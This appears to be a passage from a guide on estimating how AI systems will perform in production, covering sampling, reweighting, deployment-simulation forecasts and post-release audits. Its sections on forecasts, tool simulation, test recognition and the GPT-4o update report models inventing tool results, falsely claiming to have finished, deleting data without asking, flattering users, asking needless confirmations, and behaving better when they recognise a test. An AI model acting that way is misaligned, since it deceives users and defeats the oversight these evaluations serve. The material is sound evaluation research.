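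A classifier trained to tell test items from production inputs may be accurate for a trivial reason. If every test item ends in a question mark and few customers use one, the classifier could be right nearly every time, although the punctuation makes no difference to the answers. The evaluator therefore has to read the inputs that the classifier identified most easily. Low accuracy can hide a serious gap, because an input type that makes up 2% of production and is absent from the test set raises the best possible accuracy only from 50% to 51%. A poor classifier may also miss differences that a better one would find.

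No single measure of similarity shows how much performance will suffer. In the LENS results, different user groups were slightly more alike than different periods according to MAUVE, yet mismatched models lost twice as often across user groups. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was close to its values for random samples. The comparison with random samples is worth copying because it gives a measure's value when there is no shift.

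An evaluator can look for inputs that the test doesn't cover by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Software finds the nearest test item for each production input, and people read the inputs that are farthest from any test item. In the help-desk example, this should find many of the messages in the last row. The distance from each test item to its nearest neighbour in the test set gives a rough standard for "far", though there is no natural cut-off. The method can miss small differences that matter. For example, "Can I return this after 13 days?" and "Can I return this after 30 days?" are close together but may have opposite answers. It also doesn't show whether the test set matches the proportions of different requests in production, since a single test item can be the nearest match for thousands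 of requests.

People who read a random sample of requests can notice patterns that no one wrote an automated check for. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and saw that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, and that heavy users often pasted in templates. But a small sample can miss rare types of request. A random sample of 200 requests has an 87% chance of including a type that makes up 1% of traffic, but only an 18% chance of including one that makes up 0.1%. If a rare type could do serious harm, the evaluator should search for it directly.

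These checks compare only inputs, so they can't detect whether the correct answers have changed. To find out, someone who knows the current rules has to answer a sample of old test items without seeing the answer key.

Production records can't always supply the right answers either. GitHub found this when it evaluated its filter for leaked passwords and keys. A developer who closes an alert may have judged it false, but may also have replaced the leaked key, accepted the risk, or wanted to get on with other work. If an evaluator counted every closed alert as a false alarm, a system would get credit for hiding real leaks. GitHub advises reviewing important or ambiguous groups by hand.

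The team also read samples of the system's errors and sorted them by likely cause: the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label. When the model assessed the wrong string, they looked at how the prompt presented the input, and when a label was wrong, they corrected it. They supplemented realistic data with artificial examples of rare situations, such as placeholder passwords and missing context.

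### What a sample of logs leaves out

Even a random sample of logs represents only the requests that were logged, so it can leave out questions that people stopped asking because the system answered them badly. Suppose a help desk has 500 English-speaking customers and 500 Polish-speaking ones, each with ten questions a year. The system gets 90% of the English questions right and 40% of the Polish ones. If every Polish speaker gives up after one question, the logs will contain 5,000 English questions and 500 Polish ones, and measured accuracy will be about 85%. If everyone had kept asking, it would have been 65%.

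Some requests never appear in the production logs. Customers who heard that the product can't read photographs won't send any, and a company that finds no photographs in its logs may conclude that nobody needs the feature. People who opt out of data collection may care more about privacy than other users, and so may ask different questions. Requests can also be missing because the software crashed before saving them or the company deletes old conversations.

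WildChat is one of the best public sources of real requests, but it has several such gaps. Its users received free access for agreeing to share their data. Seegmiller and Preum started from a version without toxic conversations or messages containing personal data. They then kept only English conversations, removed duplicate prompts and used only the first turn. These choices are reasonable for their experiment, but a test set built the same way would contain no follow-up questions and would give too little weight to requests that people send repeatedly.

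In the study of Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis, left or died before the model produced a score. Following Epic's advice, they also discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, that second rule excluded 30% of sepsis cases. If the excluded patients got no useful warning, the alarm setting that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of the cases before that exclusion. The study's definition of sepsis also required that doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated would not count as a missed case.

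An evaluator can use other records to recover some of what is missing. For the help desk, these include calls to human staff, complaints, cancelled accounts and conversations that customers abandoned after one reply. The number of people who opted out is also worth publishing, since opt-outs limit how well the sample represents all users. To find out what people have stopped asking, the company may have to contact former users.

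## Estimating production performance before release

An evaluator who knows how the mix of inputs differs between the test set and production can correct the test score for the difference. Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of short questions and 60% of questions that require reading several documents. If the test set is 80% short questions and 20% multi-document questions, the test score is 88% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). If production is half short questions and half multi-document questions, the estimate for production is 77.5% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60%).

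### Reweighting the test items

The same calculation works item by item. Each item gets a weight that depends on its type:

weight = type's share of production / type's share of the test set

estimated production accuracy = sum of the weights of correctly answered items / number of items

In the example, a short question has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a multi-document question has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. On a test of 1,000 items, the system gets 760 short and 120 multi-document questions right. The estimate is therefore (760 × 0.625 + 120 × 2.5) / 1,000, which is again 77.5%. The same weights work for coverage, threshold scores or the cost of errors.

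Reweighting still requires that the test set cover every type of production input and that accuracy within each type be the same in the test set and in production. If multi-document questions involve two documents in the test set but ten in production, the 60% accuracy measured for that type is probably too high. If the true figure were 40%, production accuracy would be 67.5%. Splitting the type by number of documents would fix this, but each smaller type would have fewer test items.

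Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.8 points for the test score to 3.5 points for the production estimate, because half of the estimate depends on 200 items. If the evaluator can still choose the items, a test with 500 of each type would reduce the margin to under 2.4 points.

### Oversampling rare cases

Suppose only 2% of production questions require several documents. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 20 of them, too few to measure their accuracy to better than plus or minus 21 points. An evaluator can instead draw 200 multi-document questions and 800 short ones, each at random from its own type. The raw score on this sample is 88%, which is far too low as an estimate of production accuracy. Weighting each multi-document question by 0.1 (0.02/0.2) and each short one by 1.225 (0.98/0.8) gives an estimate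 of 94.3%. The margin of error for multi-document questions shrinks to 7 points, while the overall margin stays at about 1.5.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Oversampling a rare type always gives a better figure for that type, but it improves the overall figure only if the type contributes a lot of the uncertainty. The most precise overall estimate comes from drawing items in proportion to

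type's share of production × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

with a rough guess for the accuracy. A rare type deserves extra items if the system is close to 50% on it and close to 100% on everything else.

The gain from stratified sampling can be large when the cases of interest are rare and something helps to find them. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulated test of a text classifier where few texts belonged to the target category. The researchers divided the texts into ten groups, drew 60 from each, weighted the results to represent the full set, and repeated this 1,000 times. Random sampling gave recall estimates with almost three times the variance. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) considers studies in which a language model codes documents and people check a sample, and derives formulas for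 when stratified sampling is more precise than random sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also tests a version without groups, in which an item's chance of selection rises with the classifier's score.

### Replaying past conversations

Reweighting requires a list of input types, and nobody can list everything that people ask a general chatbot. An alternative is to have the new model respond to real conversations that people had with the current model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

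1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, with software and tools as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
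5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The method covers only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and the simulation doesn't show how users would react to the new one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only the versions that reason before answering, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and software that calls the models directly. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary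 text conversations in ChatGPT, and a company that builds its own product on the same model can't assume it will see the same rates.

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded every reply, so all the rates depend on its grading.

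OpenAI usually tests for harmful content with difficult prompts taken from production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but their failure rates are much higher than those in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable replies to 17.8% of the difficult harassment prompts. In replayed ordinary conversations, the estimated rate was 0.056% of replies, about 300 times lower.

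### How accurate the forecasts were

The best evidence comes from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, because the team committed to them before seeing the outcomes. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

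The simplest thing to predict is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over the three releases, a kind of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the replay was correct in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance (8 correct for the replay and 9 for the difficult prompts).

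The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
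| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 in the first three rows, but less accurate in the last three. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was for a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

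Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would beat the no-change assumption overall, and it did not (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies show the behaviour, the penalty is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The last two forecasts in the table worsened its result most, and the one for presenting false information as true did so even more than the one for calculator hacking. The replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This split favours the replay, because picking out the large changes removes the cases where assuming no change works well. An evaluator also can't know before release which behaviours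 will change that much.

The replay estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). That result is weaker than it looks because, after seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in how they had calculated the estimates from difficult prompts, and fixing it improved those estimates. They also corrected a mistyped rate that had favoured the replay over the no-change assumption. They report both corrections and advise against treating the p-value as confirmation of their hypothesis.

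OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all its forecasts. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a real rate of 6.7 or 15. That is useful accuracy for such rare events, but carrying over GPT-5.2's rates would have given about the same median error for GPT-5.4. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates is also less informative than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

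For a release decision, the old rates are a reasonable starting point, and the replay is most useful as a warning of large changes. Unlike the old rates, the replay can also reveal new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. But this behaviour was fairly common, and it was the only new one the team knew of in that period, so the result is weak evidence about whether the audit would find a subtler problem.

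### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users send the new model different messages. To measure each effect, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. In that replay, the model and the conversations are the real ones, so any difference from GPT-5.4's real rates comes from the environment. The original forecast used the same model and environment but GPT-5.2's conversations, so any difference between the two replays comes from the change in conversations. The two effects multiply:

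real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in second replay) × (rate in second replay / forecast)

If the first ratio is 2 and the second is 0.5, the forecast is exactly right by luck. An evaluator who looked only at the final error would miss both problems.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low, so the environment alone must have made it at least 8 times too low. The team suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since fixed.

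Evaluators can measure the environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates of misbehaviour in production. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out.

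This can help, as it does for harassment. The simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the method isn't reliable. For the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, it would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one unchanged. It works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor.

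Changes in users' messages had a smaller effect but still matter. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during those weeks. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from the old model's whole period of use, and now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice. These results don't show how well the method would work if a major new feature changed what people ask for.

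### Replaying tasks that involve tools

Replay is harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may no longer exist in the same form. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the evaluator wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff. To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access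 to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

These tasks came from the subset for which the team could recover the full state of the code, so the result may not hold for tasks that depend on outside systems. The result also depends on the judge. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the judge was a newer model, and it picked the simulated version 42% of the time. The simulation still gave a useful warning. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model.

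### When a model recognizes a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its earlier tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from production. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, including coding benchmarks, competition mathematics and tests for deception. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`, seem to have made the standard tests easy to identify. In many of the mislabelled real conversations, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

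A model may behave better when it takes a case for a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of cases it takes for real and 0.1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 99% of test cases, the test will show a misbehaviour rate of about 0.12%. In production, where it mistakes 5% of cases for tests, the rate will be 1.9%, about 16 times as high. Reweighting can't correct this, because the model behaves differently on the same type of input in test and production. A test can also overstate the production rate, if a model acts carelessly because it treats nothing in the test as real.

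A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also checked how often its written reasoning mentioned how someone might grade or monitor it. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for deceptive or disobedient behaviour and 76% of tests for cheating. The figure for the competition mathematics was only 1.5%. A mathematics score probably suffers little if the model knows it is being tested, since it has no reason to hold back, but a test of honesty may become almost meaningless.

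Newer models may be more likely to recognize a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 Codex tasks from its own staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Seriously unwanted actions occurred in 34 tasks with Astra and 73 with Sol, a reduction of 53%. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%, so awareness expressed in the reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement.

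Unspoken awareness of being tested could still explain it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so silence about testing is weaker evidence of unawareness than it was for earlier models. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

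### Using public conversations instead

Outside evaluators can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The rates they estimated from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on one behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

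An outsider also can't usually see a model's reasoning, which the graders used to judge honesty. Hiding it raised the average error for the honesty behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In a related analysis with two more models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hiding the reasoning increased the error most when the grader judged whether a model was concealing uncertainty, roughly tripling it.

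Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for six behaviours that mainly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, such as lying about tool results or falsely claiming to have finished. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That can't be a typical error in the first analysis, because six errors of that size would push its average far above 2.44. It is better read as a sign that some of these forecasts were useless. They were poor because WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

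Unlike private conversations, WildChat can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used an OpenAI model to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. This agreement is surprising because few WildChat prompts resemble Petri's scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly detect common faults, such as false statements or poorly judged refusals. If so, a good rank on either would be weak evidence that a model avoids rare and dangerous behaviour.

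### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

Finding no failures in a sample does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If failures occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in N randomly chosen replies is (1 − r)^N. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − r)^N = 0.05

For large N, r is very close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100,000 replies and no failures, the real rate could be as high as 0.003%.

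| Replies checked without finding a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The table assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the plausible rates double.

An audit for unknown problems needs more than one example, since a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Even with ten new behaviours, an expected 20 examples of each would give a 95% chance that all of them appeared at least ten times. That is a rate of 0.003%, the same figure as above but from seven times as many conversations. The audit found nothing new, but this rules out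 new behaviours more common than that only if ten examples would have been enough for the audit to detect them.

Comparing two models on rare failures also takes large samples. In the Codex replay, serious actions fell from 73 to 34 in 54,218 tasks, a 53% reduction, but with counts this small the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and an evaluator checks 50,000 of those and 50,000 of the rest without finding a failure. The highest plausible failure rate among risky conversations is then 0.006%. It would have been 0.3% with a random sample of 100,000, which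 would have included only about 1,000 risky conversations. But the limit for the other 99% of conversations rises from 0.003% to 0.006%, because the evaluator checked only about half as many of them. Oversampling therefore helps a great deal if failures are concentrated in the conversations the filter marks, but otherwise weakens the overall guarantee.

An evaluator can also oversample a model's replies to a single prompt, by generating them in a way that makes harmful ones more common and then giving each harmful one a smaller weight to compensate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 replies generated this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones for most prompts in a set of harmful requests. The evaluator therefore needs fewer replies to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a known prompt, but still has to know how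 often users send such prompts.

Replaying past conversations can't reveal failures that depend on a tool or ability the old model lacked, because none of those conversations involved it. Evaluators have to write new scenarios to find these failures. A failure in such a scenario shows what the model can do wrong, but not how often it will happen in production.

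## Checking the estimate after release

Once a system is in use, an evaluator can measure its production accuracy instead of forecasting it. The evaluator can still repeat the earlier mistakes, because the easiest cases to collect, such as complaints or approved loans, are a biased sample of what the system handled.

### Auditing a random sample

The safest method is to grade a random sample of everything users sent and compare the result with the forecast. The sample has to include timeouts, refusals and cases the system passed to a person. Graders should follow the instructions they used before release, as OpenAI's graders did when the company checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4, because stricter grading would make the system look worse. Mixing in some old test items, without telling the graders which they are, shows whether the grading has changed.

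The size of the sample depends on how large a margin of error the evaluator can accept. For a 95% margin,

cases needed = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

If the forecast is 90%, estimating the true figure to within 3 points with 95% confidence requires about 385 cases (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03²). A margin of 1.5 points requires four times as many. Total traffic hardly matters, so a small company needs almost as large a sample as a big one. If a few customers send most of the messages, the real margin is wider, because one customer's messages tend to resemble one another.

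The forecast has a margin of error too. Suppose it was 90%, give or take 2.4 points, based on 600 test items, and the audit finds 86%, give or take 3.5. The margin for the difference is √(2.4² + 3.5²), or 4.2 points, so the 4-point shortfall could be due to chance. A team that audits every week and investigates each result outside its 95% margin has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks. Drawing a second sample before acting takes little extra work and avoids most false alarms.

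### Why complaints and ratings mislead

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems. Suppose a system gives 9,000 good replies and 1,000 bad ones, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the good replies and a thumbs-down to 10% of the bad ones. The system will get 180 positive ratings and 100 negative ones, so only 64% of its ratings will be positive even though 90% of its replies are good. Ratings can also be too favourable, for instance when users like a confident answer and don't know it is wrong.

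Trends in complaints are hard to interpret too. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, these reports were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three infrastructure bugs.

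Complaints are still the best source of problems that nobody anticipated, and each one comes with an example. The evaluator then has to look for the problem in a random sample to find out how common it is. *AI Evals*, a guide by two people who teach a course on the subject, recommends including some random records in every batch of production records chosen for reading. Selecting records with negative feedback misses problems that users don't report, and a classifier that flags likely failures favours the kinds it was built to detect. Only the random records can be used to estimate a failure rate, unless the evaluator knows how likely each of the other records was to be chosen.

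### When only accepted cases have an outcome

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring, child welfare and content moderation.

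Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the bank accepts 600. A new scoring model correctly predicts the outcome for 540 of those 600, or 90%. It would have been right about only 240 of the 400 rejected applicants, so its accuracy on all applicants would be 78%, but the bank can calculate only the 90% figure from its records.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has unusually good data on this from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a scoring model on accepted applicants gave an expected default rate of 1.4% among the people it would approve, but the true rate was 21%.

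Accepting a few would-be rejections at random solves the problem. If the bank in the example also approves 40 of the 400 rejected applicants at random, and the model is right about 24 of them, each of the 40 represents ten rejected applicants. The estimate is (540 + 24 × 10) / 1,000, which is 78%. The margin of error from using only 40 cases is about 6 points. Random acceptance costs money, since many of these borrowers will default. The bank can reduce the cost by accepting people just below its cut-off more often than the riskiest applicants, as long as everyone has some chance of approval and the weights account for the different chances.

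Statistical corrections are cheaper but less dependable. On Monedo's data, reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble all applicants gave a typical error of 0.13 in the estimated ROC AUC, compared with 0.12 from ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by using an existing model to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default. Their method fills in the missing outcomes many times according to those chances and averages the results. It was less accurate in simulations where staff had overruled the scores for reasons missing from the data, and a lender without a random sample can't easily tell whether that has happened.

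Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between decision-makers. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, a model can pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are recorded, so an evaluator can compare them with those of the strict judge's 70. This works only if both judges see similar defendants, and it can't test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

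In some fields, random acceptance would be unethical, and the best available substitute is independent review. Shen, Huang and colleagues (*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal condition had intervened. Three to five experts per patient estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes could differ substantially in their predictions for the others, so testing only on known outcomes would have missed this difference. But Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as expert opinion rather than correct answers, since a model can agree with the experts and still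 be wrong.

Review is more reliable when the answer doesn't depend on an event that never took place. If a moderation system deletes a comment, for example, a reviewer can still read it and judge whether it broke the rules. Reviewers need a random sample of deleted comments mixed with published ones, without knowing which are which.

### Silent runs, limited releases and randomised comparisons

A team can introduce a new version in stages, each of which provides different evidence.

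| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The new version processes copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's replies | Crashes, speed, coverage and accuracy on the same requests as the old version | How users react and what they ask next |
| Limited release | A small share of users get the new version | Problems in full use, while few people are exposed to them | Whether the version caused a difference, if its users are volunteers or the comparison is with an earlier week |
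| Randomised comparison (A/B test) | Software assigns users to the old or new version by chance | The difference the new version makes to whatever the team measures | Anything the team doesn't measure, and effects that take longer than the test |

A silent run is efficient because both versions answer the same requests. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version alone answers 60 correctly and the old version alone answers 30 correctly. The new version is then 3 percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. If the old version's accuracy is 85%, a randomised comparison with 1,000 graded replies per version would have a margin of error of 3.0 points for the same difference. However, a silent run of an agent must block actions such as issuing refunds, so it can't show how tasks that need those actions would have ended.

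A randomised comparison should normally assign users, rather than single messages, to each version, because earlier replies and stored memories affect later replies. Anthropic notes that such tests take days or weeks and often don't explain why a measure changed. Grading a random sample of replies from each version, without telling the graders which version produced them, helps explain the change.

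### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please the user.

The update had passed both of the usual numerical checks. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

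Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers didn't specifically flag it, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial was probably large enough. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even one user in 10,000 would have been 50,000 people. The trial more likely missed the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. A model trained partly to earn good ratings will tend to earn them in a trial, whether or not it has become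 more useful. If OpenAI had graded a random sample of replies from each version for sycophancy, it would probably have noticed the change.

After two days of monitoring, including user feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. Other changes included an early trial for volunteers and public notice of updates, even subtle ones, and their known limitations. Blocking every release that feels slightly off to someone would delay many releases, so it makes sense to ask the testers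 for examples and count how often the same problem appears in a few hundred random replies from each version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy measured both offline and in real use. The offline score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two results agree well, although the offline test used messages that could provoke a bad response, while the sample came from ordinary use. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score, so a grader with no role in training would provide stronger evidence.

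### Faults that affect part of the traffic

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse for some users in spring 2026. On March 4, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning after its own tests showed only slightly lower results. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

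Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first. A random audit could easily have missed them too. If a bug affects 5% of sessions and lowers accuracy in those from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. A random sample of 385 sessions has a margin of 4 points and would include only about 19 affected sessions. If the affected sessions are the resumed ones, grading 200 of them and 200 others would reveal the 20-point gap, with a margin of about 9 points. It's therefore worth auditing separately by conditions the logs record, such as software version, session length and time since the last message.

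Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the system prompt changes. Changes that might reduce quality will also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

### Refreshing the test set

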